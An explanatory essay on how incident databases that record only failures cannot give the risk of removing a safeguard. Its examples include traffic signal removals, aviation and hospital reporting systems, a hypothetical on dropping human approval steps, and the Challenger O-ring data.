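# Selection Bias in Incident Databases and the Safety of Removing Safeguards

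## Safeguards, incident records and rates

An incident database collects reports of events that caused harm or came close to causing it. Aviation has kept such databases for decades, other transport industries and hospitals have adopted the practice, and people have recently started databases for artificial intelligence. Readers may consult them to learn how dangerous it is to remove a safeguard, such as when a city takes down a traffic light, a hospital drops a second check on prescriptions, or a company stops asking a person to approve its software's actions in advance. People may report a removal that ends badly, but they usually have nothing to report when nothing happens. The database therefore contains the failures but not the total number of removals. This is a form of selection bias, because whether a case enters the data depends on how it turned out.

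### Removing a traffic signal

A *safeguard* is a rule, device, check or person whose purpose is to prevent or limit a harm, such as a traffic signal at a road junction. A *withdrawal* is the deliberate removal or relaxation of a safeguard, as when a city replaces the signal with stop signs. A signal failure during a storm is not a withdrawal, because it is not deliberate. A crash at the junction is an *incident*. *Exposure* is the number of opportunities for an incident, which a traffic engineer might count in vehicles crossing or years of operation. A *rate* is the number of incidents divided by the exposure.

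Incident counts can easily mislead when they aren't adjusted for exposure. Airlines had 51 accidents in 2025, 16% more than the five-year average of 44, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. With 38.7 million flights that year, the accident rate was 1.32 per million flights, about 4% above the five-year average of 1.27. Most of the increase in accidents came from extra flying.

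The US Federal Highway Administration's *Criteria for Removing Traffic Signals* (1980) compared crashes before and after signals were removed. Researchers contacted more than 100 state, county and city authorities, visited 31 of them, and reviewed their files on removed signals. At 191 urban junctions where two-way stop signs replaced the signal, the average number of crashes went from 2.46 to 2.38 a year, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Right-angle collisions rose 51%, while rear-end collisions fell 49%. A database that collected only right-angle collisions after signal removals would have made the practice look clearly harmful.

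The average also combined junctions with opposite results. At 15 junctions where drivers had a poor view around the corner, crashes rose from 2.03 a year to 4.85. At 26 quieter junctions that got stop signs on every approach, they fell from 1.70 to 0.68. The averages exclude another 42 sites where the attempt to remove a signal failed. If any of those attempts failed because of crashes, the averages make removal look safer than it was.

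These figures are rates per junction per year, which can exceed 1. A *risk* is a probability, so it needs a unit of exposure small enough that two incidents rarely fall into the same one, such as a single vehicle crossing. At a junction with 10,000 vehicles on a weekday, the Federal Highway Administration's rule of thumb gives 3.2 million crossings a year, so 2.46 crashes a year would be a risk of about 0.8 per million crossings.

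### The four cells

Every unit of exposure falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the safeguard was in place and whether an incident followed.

| | Incident | No incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Safeguard withdrawn** | *a* | *b* |
| **Safeguard kept** | *c* | *d* |

Three quantities come out of the table:

- Withdrawal risk = *a* / (*a* + *b*)
- Baseline risk = *c* / (*c* + *d*)
- Excess risk = withdrawal risk − baseline risk

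Withdrawal risk matters to anyone who has to deal with a removal that is already settled, such as an insurer or the local ambulance service. Baseline risk is useful for deciding whether the present arrangement is safe enough or needs a further safeguard. Someone deciding whether to drop the safeguard needs the excess risk, because that is the harm the withdrawal itself adds. A council that saw only the 2.38 crashes a year at junctions without signals might well put the signals back, even though the rate with signals was 2.46.

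Strictly, the baseline is the risk that the same places would have had over the same period if the safeguard had stayed. Nobody can observe that risk, so the figure from the years before the removal serves as a stand-in. *Crash reductions related to traffic signal removal in Philadelphia* (1997) estimates the baseline more carefully. It uses crash and traffic data from a comparison group of junctions to model how many crashes a signal-controlled junction of one-way streets normally has at a given volume of traffic. It then estimates how many crashes the converted junctions would have had with their signals still up, and compares that estimate with the actual count. Replacing signals with stop signs on all approaches was associated with about 24% fewer crashes. Excess risk can thus be negative, which means a safeguard can do net harm.

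Deciding whether to remove a safeguard requires weighing the excess risk against the money and time saved. The Federal Highway Administration put the yearly cost of a typical signal at $1,400 and the yearly cost of removing it and maintaining stop signs at $340, a saving of $1,060. At the average junction, where removal brought no detectable change in crashes, that saving is a reason to remove the signal. At junctions with poor sight lines, the same saving would have come with 2.82 extra crashes a year, or about $376 saved per additional crash. Removal also saves drivers about 10 seconds per vehicle, or nearly 8,900 hours a year over 3.2 million crossings. People can disagree about how many hours of waiting are worth one collision, but they need an estimate of the extra crashes to make the comparison.

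An incident database can fill at most the left-hand column of the table, with cases from *a* and *c*, and only if the reports note whether the safeguard was in place. The right-hand column stays empty. The signal researchers could fill all four cells because traffic departments keep a file on each junction, often with traffic counts, whether or not anybody crashes there. A failure-only record, which includes a case only if something went wrong after a safeguard was gone, covers less than an ordinary incident database because it holds only *a*.

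The database may not hold all of *a* either. The *reporting rate* is the share of incidents that reach the database, and it can be very low. *Rate or Risk* (Jackman, 2019) repeats a joke by Michael Watkins of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, that the easy way to reduce the rate of runway incidents is to stop reporting them. Watkins's serious point was that in some countries pilots and controllers can lose their jobs when two aircraft come too close together. A control centre there will probably show a rate of zero, and its true risk is unknown.

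### What incident databases are for

None of this is a defect in the databases, given what they were built to do. Aviation is the clearest example. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts that six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same location. The crew told their company, which warned its own pilots, but no channel existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

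The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) became that channel. NASA has run it since April 1976, with funding from the FAA. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in confidential accounts of things that went wrong or nearly did, and expert analysts read them, remove the names and alert whoever can fix the problem. By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Many of the results are small and practical. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an X on pavement that crews might mistake for a live taxiway. Another alert identified two charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern.

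This kind of work does not need statistics. *A Tale of Two Stories* (Cook, Woods and Miller, 1997) recounts an example that Charles Billings, who designed the system, gave at a patient-safety workshop. After taking off from Los Angeles in a Lockheed 1011, a pilot needed full aileron to stop the aircraft rolling over. Two spoilers, panels on the wing that reduce lift, had been up since the plane left the ramp, and the cockpit had no instrument that could show this. Billings's staff passed the warning on within 24 hours, without waiting for a second report. "Counting incidents is a waste of time," Billings told the workshop, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows the population that the reports come from.

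William Reynard, a later director of the system, made the same distinction in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, writing that other systems assemble statistics, while the ASRS exists to learn from the participants why an event happened. He also remarked that "it is impossible to document a non-event". He meant accidents that the system had prevented, but the removal of a safeguard without consequence is also a non-event.

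The handbook chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* gives as one argument for such systems that incidents are common enough to analyse statistically, while accidents are too rare. The same chapter also shows the limits of counts without exposure data. Between 1997 and 2000, direct employees of US railroads suffered 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries, and contractors suffered 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries. Deaths make up a larger share of the contractors' casualties, which could mean that contractors do more dangerous work or that they report fewer of their injuries. Without the number of workers in each group, the figures cannot show which group faces the greater risk.

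The first argument on the chapter's list is more directly relevant to safeguards. Reports of near misses often identify the barrier that prevented an accident, and ASRS analysts record what allowed the people involved to recover. These records are evidence that a safeguard has worked and that somebody once needed it, but they don't show how often people need it.

Events also pass through several filters before they reach the public ASRS database. The FAA's *Business Rules* for the data state that less than 20% of submitted reports end up there, and that reports about accidents go to the accident investigators instead. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify what reporters write. One filter particularly affects reports of withdrawn safeguards. People who report a rule violation to the ASRS can avoid a penalty for it, but only if the violation was inadvertent, so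 a pilot who deliberately skips a required check and lands safely has little reason to report it.

International aviation rules separate accidents from incidents by outcome. Under these rules, which BAAI's *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13* reproduces, a serious incident is one in which an accident nearly occurred, and the difference between the two "lies only in the result". *Defining an “AI Incident”*, from the AI Incident Database, a public collection modeled on aviation's records, gives the example of a cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. For questions about safeguards, it is simpler to use "incident" for both.

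Aviation has ways other than incident reporting to collect data on flights without incidents. The National Academies' *Sample Surveys*, part of a review of a survey of pilots and other frontline staff, points out that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) cannot produce statistically valid estimates because it is not a probability sample, one in which a known chance mechanism picks the cases. A survey of randomly selected respondents can cover flights both with and without incidents.

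### Forty incidents

Suppose a database contains 40 incidents and nothing else. Each incident followed the removal of a human approval step, a point where a person had to say yes before a system could act. Suppose also that each incident came from a separate removal, and that one removal counts as one unit of exposure.

In the table, *a* is 40, or more if some incidents went unreported. Cell *b* is blank. It would count the *unrecorded successes*, the removals after which nothing went wrong, and there might be 5 or 50,000 of them. Cells *c* and *d* are also blank, because nobody collected cases in which the approval step stayed in place.

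A manager who is thinking of dropping an approval step could learn from the 40 reports what sort of action went through, whether an approver would have had the information to stop it, and how soon after the removal the trouble came. If the same weakness appears in six of them, it is probably worth fixing before removing the step. But the decision depends on the excess risk, and the database lacks three of the four numbers needed to calculate it. The withdrawal risk alone requires *b*, which the 40 reports can't supply. The missing *c* also matters because people approve bad actions, especially when they have hundreds of requests to get through, so some of the 40 incidents might have happened even with an approver in place.

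## Why records of failures alone cannot give the risk of withdrawal

The reports lack two numbers needed to calculate a withdrawal risk from the 40 incidents: how many approval steps organisations removed, and what share of the incidents that followed reached the database.

### Two missing numbers

Let *N* be the number of withdrawals and *r* the reporting rate. From here on, *a* stands for the incidents after withdrawal that the database recorded, which may be fewer than actually occurred. If the database captures a share *r* of the incidents, then *a* equals *r* times the true number, so the true number is *a*/*r*. Dividing by the number of withdrawals gives

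Withdrawal risk = *a* / (*r* × *N*)

Each of the five situations below would put exactly 40 reports in the database.

| Withdrawals (*N*) | Reporting rate (*r*) | True number of incidents | Withdrawal risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 100% | 40 | 80% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 40 | 1% |
| 400,000 | 100% | 40 | 0.01% |
| 400,000 | 10% | 400 | 0.1% |
| 400,000 | 1% | 4,000 | 1% |

Someone who has only the reports can't tell which row is the real one. The reports rule out only values of *r* × *N* below 40, because incidents can't outnumber withdrawals.

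Ignoring the unrecorded successes makes removal look more dangerous than it is, and ignoring the unreported incidents makes it look safer than it is. Knowing only one of the two numbers is not enough to work out the risk. Even if somebody counted all 400,000 withdrawals, the risk in the table would still range from 0.01% to 1%, because the number of unreported incidents would still be unknown.

Collecting more reports doesn't fix this. The economist Charles Manski distinguishes between uncertainty due to a small sample and uncertainty that would remain even with an unlimited one, and this problem is the second kind. If the database grew to 4,000 reports, that could mean either that the risk is a hundred times higher than anyone thought or that there were a hundred times as many withdrawals.

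Researchers have measured the reporting rate *r* in a few areas of medicine, and the results vary widely. The handbook chapter *Detection and Notification* quotes a report on the incident scheme of Britain's Royal College of Anaesthetists, according to which doctors' own reports pick up only about 30% of the incidents that an independent observer would. *N* was also unknown for this scheme, because even the Department of Health did not know how many anaesthetics doctors gave in a year. The same chapter describes a study of nine hospital units over eight months, in which researchers looked for harm from drugs in three ways. Chart review found 398 events, a computer program that searched for warning signs found 275, and voluntary reports found 23. Together they found 617 different events, so the reporting rate was about 4%. The true rate was probably lower, because the methods found so few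 of the same events that there must have been others that none of them found.

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) checked hospitals' records against patient harm that its own reviewers had already found. Hospitals answered questions about 266 events, and 49% of those were missing from their reporting and surveillance systems, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). For another 16% the answer was unclear, so the hospitals had captured between 35% and 51% of the events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that staff often did not consider the missing events to be harm, or said that capturing them was not standard practice.

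The rate also changes over time. In 2012 the same office found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review. If the two studies measured the same thing, a hospital with the same amount of patient harm in both periods would have seen its incident count at least double.

A national database misses still more events, because hospitals do not report everything they capture. HHS OIG's *Hospitals reported few captured patient harm events to CMS and States* examined 94 events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to outside authorities, and they reported 5. The sample is small, but it suggests that an outside database can record a much smaller share of events than the hospitals that report to it.

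Some database operators acknowledge that both numbers are missing. In March 2026 the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), launched a combined database of adverse events after drugs, vaccines and other products. The FDA warns users that the reports cannot establish how often an event occurs. Reed Smith's *FDA launching unified adverse event monitoring system* includes a longer version of the warning, which gives two reasons. Events may be under-reported, which leaves *r* unknown, and there is a lack of information about how often people use the product, which leaves *N* unknown.

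### Selection on the outcome

*Selection on the outcome* means choosing which cases to study by how they turned out. A record of failures alone is selected this way, and 100% of the withdrawals in it ended in an incident. The figure would be 100% whether the real risk were 80% or 0.01%, so it gives no information about the risk.

Some information survives this selection. *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling* (2026) states the general result that a sample that depends only on the outcome preserves how common an exposure was among the cases, but doesn't identify how common the outcome is in the population. An incident database can therefore show what share of incidents followed a withdrawal, but not what share of withdrawals led to an incident. People easily confuse these two shares, which can be very different. For example, all lottery winners bought a ticket, but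 almost no tickets win.

In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, the economists Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that this problem is serious in road safety research because much of it relies on police accident reports, which exist only where a crash happened. They argue that to learn what seat belts do, a researcher must also observe belted drivers who never crash. A well-known workaround from 1986 compares a belted driver with an unbelted passenger who goes through the same crash in the same car. This can show how much a belt helps once a crash has begun, but not whether drivers take more risks, and so crash more often, because they feel protected.

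An approval step could have the same kind of hidden effect. People who know that somebody will check their requests may check them less carefully themselves. Removing the approver might change how many bad actions people propose, as well as how many go through. An analyst who has only forty reports of bad actions that went through can't separate these two effects.

Selecting cases by their outcome also hides what people did right. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) gives the example of an engine failure, which leaves the pilot little time to work out what is wrong and respond. Accident files contain the flights on which the response came too late. Flights on which the pilot acted in time could show what to teach other pilots, but someone has to identify those flights first. Engineers discussing the space shuttle Challenger's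 last launch similarly looked only at earlier flights with damaged seals.

### Adding incidents with the safeguard in place

Suppose the database also includes 10 incidents that happened while an approver was still in place. Now 40 of the 50 incidents, or 80%, followed a withdrawal. This does not show that removal makes an incident four times as likely, because the database leaves out the cases, with or without an approver, in which no incident happened.

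Whether that is right depends on how many organisations had removed the step. Let *N*₁ be the number of approval steps that organisations removed, *N*₀ the number that they kept, and *c* the recorded incidents with the step in place. Each step counts as one exposure. If the reporting rate is the same in both groups, the risk ratio, meaning withdrawal risk divided by baseline risk, is

[*a* / (*r* × *N*₁)] ÷ [*c* / (*r* × *N*₀)] = (*a* / *c*) ÷ (*N*₁ / *N*₀)

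The reporting rate cancels, leaving the odds of withdrawal among incidents divided by the odds of withdrawal among all exposures. (Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it, so a share of 80% is odds of 4.) In the database, the odds among incidents are 40/10 = 4. The odds among all exposures have to come from a source other than the database.

| Share of all exposures without the safeguard | Odds of withdrawal among exposures | Risk ratio |
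| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 80% | 4 | 1 |
| 95% | 19 | about 0.2 |

So the same 50 reports are compatible with a risk after removal that is four times as high as with the safeguard in place, the same, or about one fifth as high. The risk is higher after removal only if withdrawals make up a larger share of the incidents than of all exposures.

The assumption of equal reporting rates is strong. If an incident after a removal is twice as likely to reach the database as one with the approver in place, perhaps because an approver who let something through prefers to keep quiet, a recorded ratio of 4 means a true ratio of 2. The bias could also go the other way, because people may not notice that something went wrong when no approver is watching.

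Even with equal reporting, the ratio measures the effect of removal only if the places that removed the safeguard were otherwise comparable to those that kept it. Jun and Lee (2020), in *Causal inference under outcome-based sampling with monotonicity assumptions*, prove that under this condition, case records plus a sample of the whole population are enough to obtain the causal risk ratio. The result is exact even when incidents are common.

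Jun and Lee also work out what to do when the groups are not comparable. One example combines a survey of drug-trafficking gangs in Rio de Janeiro with the Brazilian census to ask whether being out of school leads young people into gangs. Those who leave school probably differ from those who stay in many other ways, so Jun and Lee assume only that being out of school never keeps anyone out of a gang, and that those who left would have been at least as likely to join as those who stayed, even if they had stayed too. The ratio of the odds then gives an upper limit on the effect, here a factor of about 15.

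For an approval step, the corresponding assumptions are that removing it never prevents an incident, and that organisations removed it at places at least as risky as those where they kept it. A ratio of 4 would then mean that removal multiplies the risk by between 1 and 4. The first assumption can fail, as the signal removals in Philadelphia suggest.

The same risk ratio can also correspond to very different excess risks. A ratio of 4 could mean that the risk rises from 20% to 80%, or from 0.0025% to 0.01%. The excess risk is 60 percentage points in the first case and 0.0075 in the second, and most people would not make the same decision in both.

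### "Most accidents involved a missing barrier"

Accident reviews often conclude that most accidents involved a missing barrier, but this leaves out how often the barrier is missing across all operations. If 80% of accidents happened in operations without a certain check, and 80% of all operations run without it, then operations with and without the check have accidents at the same rate.

"Missing" is also broader than "withdrawn", because it can include barriers that broke down or were never installed. An investigator who knows how an accident unfolded can nearly always name something that would have stopped it. Nobody checks uneventful operations for missing barriers in the same way, and they might lack just as many. A fair comparison would apply the same checklist to the accidents and to a sample of uneventful operations.

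A risk ratio above 1 also does not mean that the missing barrier caused every accident in which it was missing. In the case where half of all exposures had no approver and the ratio is 4, full reporting would show 10 incidents in the group with an approver and 40 in the group without one. If the groups were comparable and removing the approver never prevents an incident, about 10 of those 40 incidents would have happened anyway, and removal caused about 30.

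Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, observe that in high-profile incidents, harm often comes from errors that take effect automatically without sufficient controls. That may well be true of those incidents, but a rate of harm must also count the systems that run without such controls and do no harm, and records of incidents leave those out.

They then analyse Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a configuration error in newly deployed software reactivated dormant code. Their model sets expected loss equal to the probability of failure, times the probability that a failure causes harm, times the size of the harm. They use $440 million for the expected loss, 0.9 for the probability of harm and $500 million for its size, and obtain a failure probability of about 98% per deployment.

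The $440 million was the loss on one deployment, which became famous because it went so badly. It is not an expected loss, which is an average over all deployments, including those on which nothing happened. If the firm had lost $45 million, the same arithmetic would have given a failure probability of 10%, so the result depends on the size of the loss, not on how often deployments fail. If one deployment in 1,000 failed like this, the expected loss per deployment would be about $450,000, and an expensive new control would be much harder to justify. Srivastava and Sah call the case illustrative and say that their framework still needs testing on data, but the 98% figure shouldn't be used even as an illustration.

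### The range of answers the data allow

Failure records can be useful even if they can't give a single number for the risk. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) proposes first finding the range of values consistent with the data alone, then determining how far each added assumption narrows it. He calls this *partial identification*.

Suppose a company removed 1,000 approval steps, followed up 600 of them, found that 40 of those removals led to incidents, and lost track of the other 400. The risk was 4% if none of the 400 led to an incident and 44% if all of them did. This range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the outcomes are missing. A larger company with the same share missing would have a range just as wide.

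A failure-only record is an extreme case of missing outcomes. If we know the number of withdrawals (4,000) but not the reporting rate, we can conclude only that the risk is between 1% and 100% from the 40 reports. If we don't know the number of withdrawals either, the lower end falls almost to zero.

Outside limits help a great deal. Suppose a survey of companies puts the number of withdrawals between 2,000 and 10,000, and that the reporting rate lies in the range for American hospitals, between 35% and 51%. Then:

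- Lowest risk = 40 / (0.51 × 10,000) = 0.8%
- Highest risk = 40 / (0.35 × 2,000) = 5.7%

The upper limit on the risk is about seven times the lower one. Uncertainty about the number of withdrawals contributes a factor of 5, and uncertainty about the reporting rate only about 1.5, so getting a better count of withdrawals should take priority. Narrowing that count to between 4,000 and 5,000 would put the risk between 1.6% and 2.9%.

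Upper and lower limits on the share of exposures without a safeguard also give limits on the risk ratio. If 80% of incidents followed a withdrawal, and between 50% and 70% of all exposures had no safeguard, the ratio is between 1.7 and 4. A very rough survey could establish this. If the survey could only place the share between 50% and 90%, the ratio could be above or below 1.

These ranges are only as reliable as the limits used to calculate them. There is no particular reason to think that companies report AI failures at the same rate as hospitals record harm to patients. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

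King and Zeng (2002), in *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies*, show how much even a rough range for how common an outcome is can narrow estimates of risk. In their example, taken from Manski, 60% of heart patients smoke, against 49% of healthy people. These data include a comparison group, which a record of failures alone lacks. Even so, if nobody knows how common heart disease is, a smoker's risk could be anything from 0 to 100%, and smoking could add anywhere from 0 to 11 percentage points. If between 5% and 15% of the population has the disease, a smoker's risk is between 6% and 18%, and smoking adds between 2.1 and 5.6 points.

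They prefer a range to a best guess, and their reason applies directly to withdrawals. A bad guess usually does limited damage because the data gradually outweigh it. Here the data contain no information about the missing number, so a bad guess keeps distorting the answer however many cases are added. Cooper, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs*, are still developing ways to compute such ranges automatically, so that applied researchers can use them when the usual assumptions fail.

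### What failure-only records can show

A single incident is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen. In 2012, for example, a routine software update cost a trading firm hundreds of millions of dollars before people managed to stop it.

Records also show how a failure unfolds, which engineers often need to know. The reactivation of dormant code at Knight Capital gives them something specific to check before the next deployment, however rare such failures are. The FAA considers the aviation system's reports good for spotting hazards but generally not for measuring trends. The FDA likewise looks for clusters of reports that might point to a previously unknown risk, and such a cluster is a reason to start a study that has a denominator.

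Maheshri and Winston are more critical of crash records, and know of no persuasive account of how findings from crashes alone could reliably guide expensive safety policy. They seem right about deciding whether a measure is worth its cost, because that requires a rate. But their view seems too strong for finding and fixing a particular hazard, since NASA's staff needed only one report about raised spoilers to know that they should warn other crews.

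Finally, a record of failures alone gives a minimum count of harm. Forty reports mean at least 40 incidents if the reports are true and no two describe the same event. Neither condition is guaranteed. The FDA, for example, does not verify the reports in its database.

Incident records can sometimes establish a minimum risk, even when the reporting rate is unknown. The reporting rate can't exceed 100%, so the withdrawal risk is at least *a*/*N*. If only 100 organisations could have removed the approval step, each once, then 40 genuine incidents mean the risk is 40% or more.

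### Many vivid cases

Forty detailed accounts of failures cannot give the risk of removing a safeguard without a denominator, the total number of times it was removed. Asking for that number can sound like an excuse to somebody who has just read the accounts, because so many cases seem to show that removal is dangerous.

Incident reports do count as evidence for someone who already has some idea of *N*, the number of organisations that removed the step. A manager who believed that about 1,000 had removed it, at a risk of 0.1% each, would have expected one incident. Forty reported incidents should make her revise her estimate of either the risk or *N*, but she can't tell from the reports which one is wrong. The main point in dispute is therefore the number of withdrawals, and more case histories won't resolve it.

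Vivid details in an incident report show how bad the incident was, which matters for the decision, but they don't show how often such incidents happen. People probably report a larger share of dramatic incidents than of dull ones, so a database full of dramatic incidents may mostly reflect what people choose to report.

The same reasoning could be used against safeguards such as vaccines. The FDA's new database includes reports of illness after vaccination, but not the number of people who were vaccinated and stayed well. Fiscus (2026), in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, expects the public display to produce more claims of vaccine injury, despite the disclaimers. Anyone who thinks reports of bad outcomes after withdrawal are enough to condemn withdrawal would have to accept that the vaccine reports are enough to condemn vaccines.

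A better argument for keeping the safeguard is that precaution can be right even when the risk is unknown. Suppose that removing an approval step saves $10,000 and an incident costs $1 million. Removal then saves money on average only if the excess risk is below 1%. Assume that the baseline risk is close to zero, so the excess risk is about equal to the withdrawal risk. The range of 0.8% to 5.7% leaves the decision open, while the range of 1.6% to 2.9% settles it in favour of keeping the step. If an incident costs $100 million, the threshold drops to 0.01%, and even the wider range is far above it.

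When the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible and the safeguard is only a small burden, it can be reasonable to keep the safeguard without an estimate of the risk of removing it. The organisation can still remove it later, once somebody has measured that risk. This argument depends on how bad the harm would be and how small the burden is, so it would be about as strong with 4 reports as with 40.

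The case for keeping a safeguard is weaker when the safeguard itself does harm. Some quieter American junctions had fewer crashes after stop signs replaced their traffic signals, so keeping the signals there would not have been the cautious choice. A patient who stops taking a heart drug after reading a list of alarming reports has also withdrawn a safeguard. In its notice, the FDA advises patients to talk to their doctor before stopping a medicine.

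## Which way the error runs

If every withdrawal in a database ended in an incident, the database makes removal look far more dangerous than it probably is. This error can lead people to keep a safeguard for too long. But when people compare two conditions using only failures, the missing successes can also hide a danger. This happened on the night before the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger.

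### Seven flights with damaged seals

Two solid-fuel booster rockets lifted the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments (a *field joint*) against the hot gas inside. After each flight, engineers inspected the rings of the recovered boosters for heat damage, meaning erosion or signs that gas had blown past a ring.

On January 27, 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 31°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below that temperature. Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes how Thiokol reversed this recommendation during a teleconference with NASA. Somebody pointed out that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F. When NASA asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to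 quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Thiokol's managers went off the line for half an hour and came back in favour of launching. Robert Lund, vice president for engineering, later said that they had ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, which they couldn't do. The next day gas leaked through a field joint in the right booster, and all seven astronauts died.

The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley analysed the decision to launch *Challenger* in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). Cherry reprints its introduction in a teaching handout, also called *Challenger*. By the statisticians' account, a plot of the seven earlier flights with damaged field-joint rings played an important part in the discussion before the launch. The flight at 53°F had three incidents of damage, the flight at 75°F had two, and the five in between had one each. The points formed a U,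 and participants concluded that the flight history showed no effect of temperature. Cherry wonders whether they would have read the plot correctly if the 75°F flight had had one damaged ring instead of two.

The plot left out the flights without damage, because people thought that those flights held no information about temperature. Here are all the flights with a known outcome:

| Joint temperature | Field-joint damage | No damage |
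| --- | --- | --- |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

All four cold flights had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones (16%). The Commission reported 3 of 20, but its flight table shows that the boosters from one warm flight sank at sea, so nobody knows the condition of their rings.

If temperature made no difference and damage struck seven of the 23 flights at random, the four coldest flights would all have damage about once in 250 times. That figure slightly overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after looking at the data.

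The difference in damage between cold and warmer flights remains among flights whose field joints were tested at a higher air pressure. NASA began using that pressure in its preflight tests in February 1984, and it could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the rings. All four cold flights came after the change, so the pressure, rather than the cold, might have caused their damage. But among the 15 of 23 flights tested at the higher pressure, damage occurred on all 4 cold flights and on only 2 of the 11 warmer ones.

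The pattern is weaker in the boosters as a whole. If the nozzle joints, which had a different design, are included, 10 of the 19 warmer flights showed some heat damage. An engineer who grouped all the joints together would have seen damage on 100% of the colder flights and 53% of the warmer ones, and might reasonably have found that difference less alarming.

### How likely was a disaster?

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the 23 flights to estimate the probability that a field joint would fail catastrophically, and got at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. A 2% risk of killing the crew is still very high, but postponing the launch until the temperature reached 60°F would have removed most of the estimated danger.

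The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* shows how such an estimate works, using the same flights. A fitted curve relates temperature to the chance that the first ring in a joint erodes. Each drop of 10°F multiplies the odds of erosion by about 5.5, with a 90% interval from roughly 2 to 16. The test pressure has no detectable effect. The calculation for one joint at 31°F then runs as follows:

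1. The first ring erodes: 95%.
2. Gas blows past it, given that it eroded: 29%.
3. The second ring erodes too, given both of those: 29%.
4. The second ring fails, given that it eroded: unknown, because it had never happened in flight.

The probabilities of the first three steps multiply to about 8%. If the fourth probability were one in four, the 90% interval for a failure in at least one of the six field joints would run from 1% to 12%. The committee offered this calculation only to illustrate the method. Most of the uncertainty arises because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any previous flight, and the interval for the first step alone runs from 50% to 100%. So NASA could have learned from the complete data that damage became more common in the cold, which was the point in dispute that night, but could not have determined the risk.

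### Did anyone have the full plot?

The story of the plot has become a standard lesson in statistics, but part of it is doubtful. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, report that the engineers knew the O-ring temperatures of only two earlier flights, the ones at 53°F and 75°F. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and much other data the previous September but received none of it. None of the 13 charts that Thiokol prepared for the teleconference plotted damage against temperature.

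Their version fits the testimony better, since the argument that night was largely about those two flights. It also means the selection was worse, because people were comparing two failures rather than seven. And it shifts the blame away from the chart, since a better one could not have restored the missing successes in an evening. Somebody at NASA would have had to collect the temperatures for the uneventful flights beforehand, when nobody had an obvious reason to do so.

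The engineers had evidence that did not depend on a denominator. At 53°F the grease between the rings was jet black over a wide arc, while at 75°F the stain was smaller and greyer. In a bench test, a colleague of Boisjoly's squeezed an O-ring between two plates and drew the plates apart. The ring kept contact at 100°F, but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than 10 minutes at 50°F. This evidence was a good reason to fear the cold whatever the flight record showed, although full-size motors had sealed properly in ground tests at 47 to 50°F.

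Launching the shuttle at 31°F went beyond past experience but did not withdraw a safeguard. Even so, leaving out the launches without problems is the same omission that a failure-only record makes. Cold launches correspond to withdrawals, and warm launches correspond to cases where the safeguard stayed.

NASA had actually withdrawn a safeguard in the months before the Challenger accident. In July 1985, after serious erosion in a nozzle joint, its booster manager imposed a launch constraint, a rule that the shuttle could not fly again until the problem was dealt with. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger, and all six returned safely. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called this decision-making "a kind of Russian roulette". In this case people could see the successes and read too much into them. Even if every flight had a one-in-ten chance of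 disaster, six in a row would return safely about half the time.

### Rare withdrawals and common ones

The table of flights also shows when missing successes hide a danger and when they exaggerate one. Of the damaged flights, 4 were cold and 3 were warm, so cold flights look about a third more prone to damage. But there were only 4 cold flights in all, compared with 19 warm ones. The risk ratio is the ratio of failures divided by the ratio of exposures, here (4/3) ÷ (4/19), so the risk of damage was about 6.3 times as high in the cold.

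Raw incident counts make removing a safeguard look safer than it is when safeguards were removed less often than they were kept, as with the cold launches. The counts make removal look more dangerous than it is when safeguards were removed more often, as in the earlier example where 95% of all exposures had no approver.

Some collections leave out successes unequally between cases with a safeguard and cases without one. A file of fatal crashes, for instance, lacks the crashes that everyone survived because they wore seat belts.

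### Dropping safeguards where the risk is low

Even with all four cells filled in, the table does not settle whether removing a safeguard is safe, because people seldom choose at random where to remove one. *Non-random withdrawal* means the places that lost the safeguard already differed in risk from the places that kept it.

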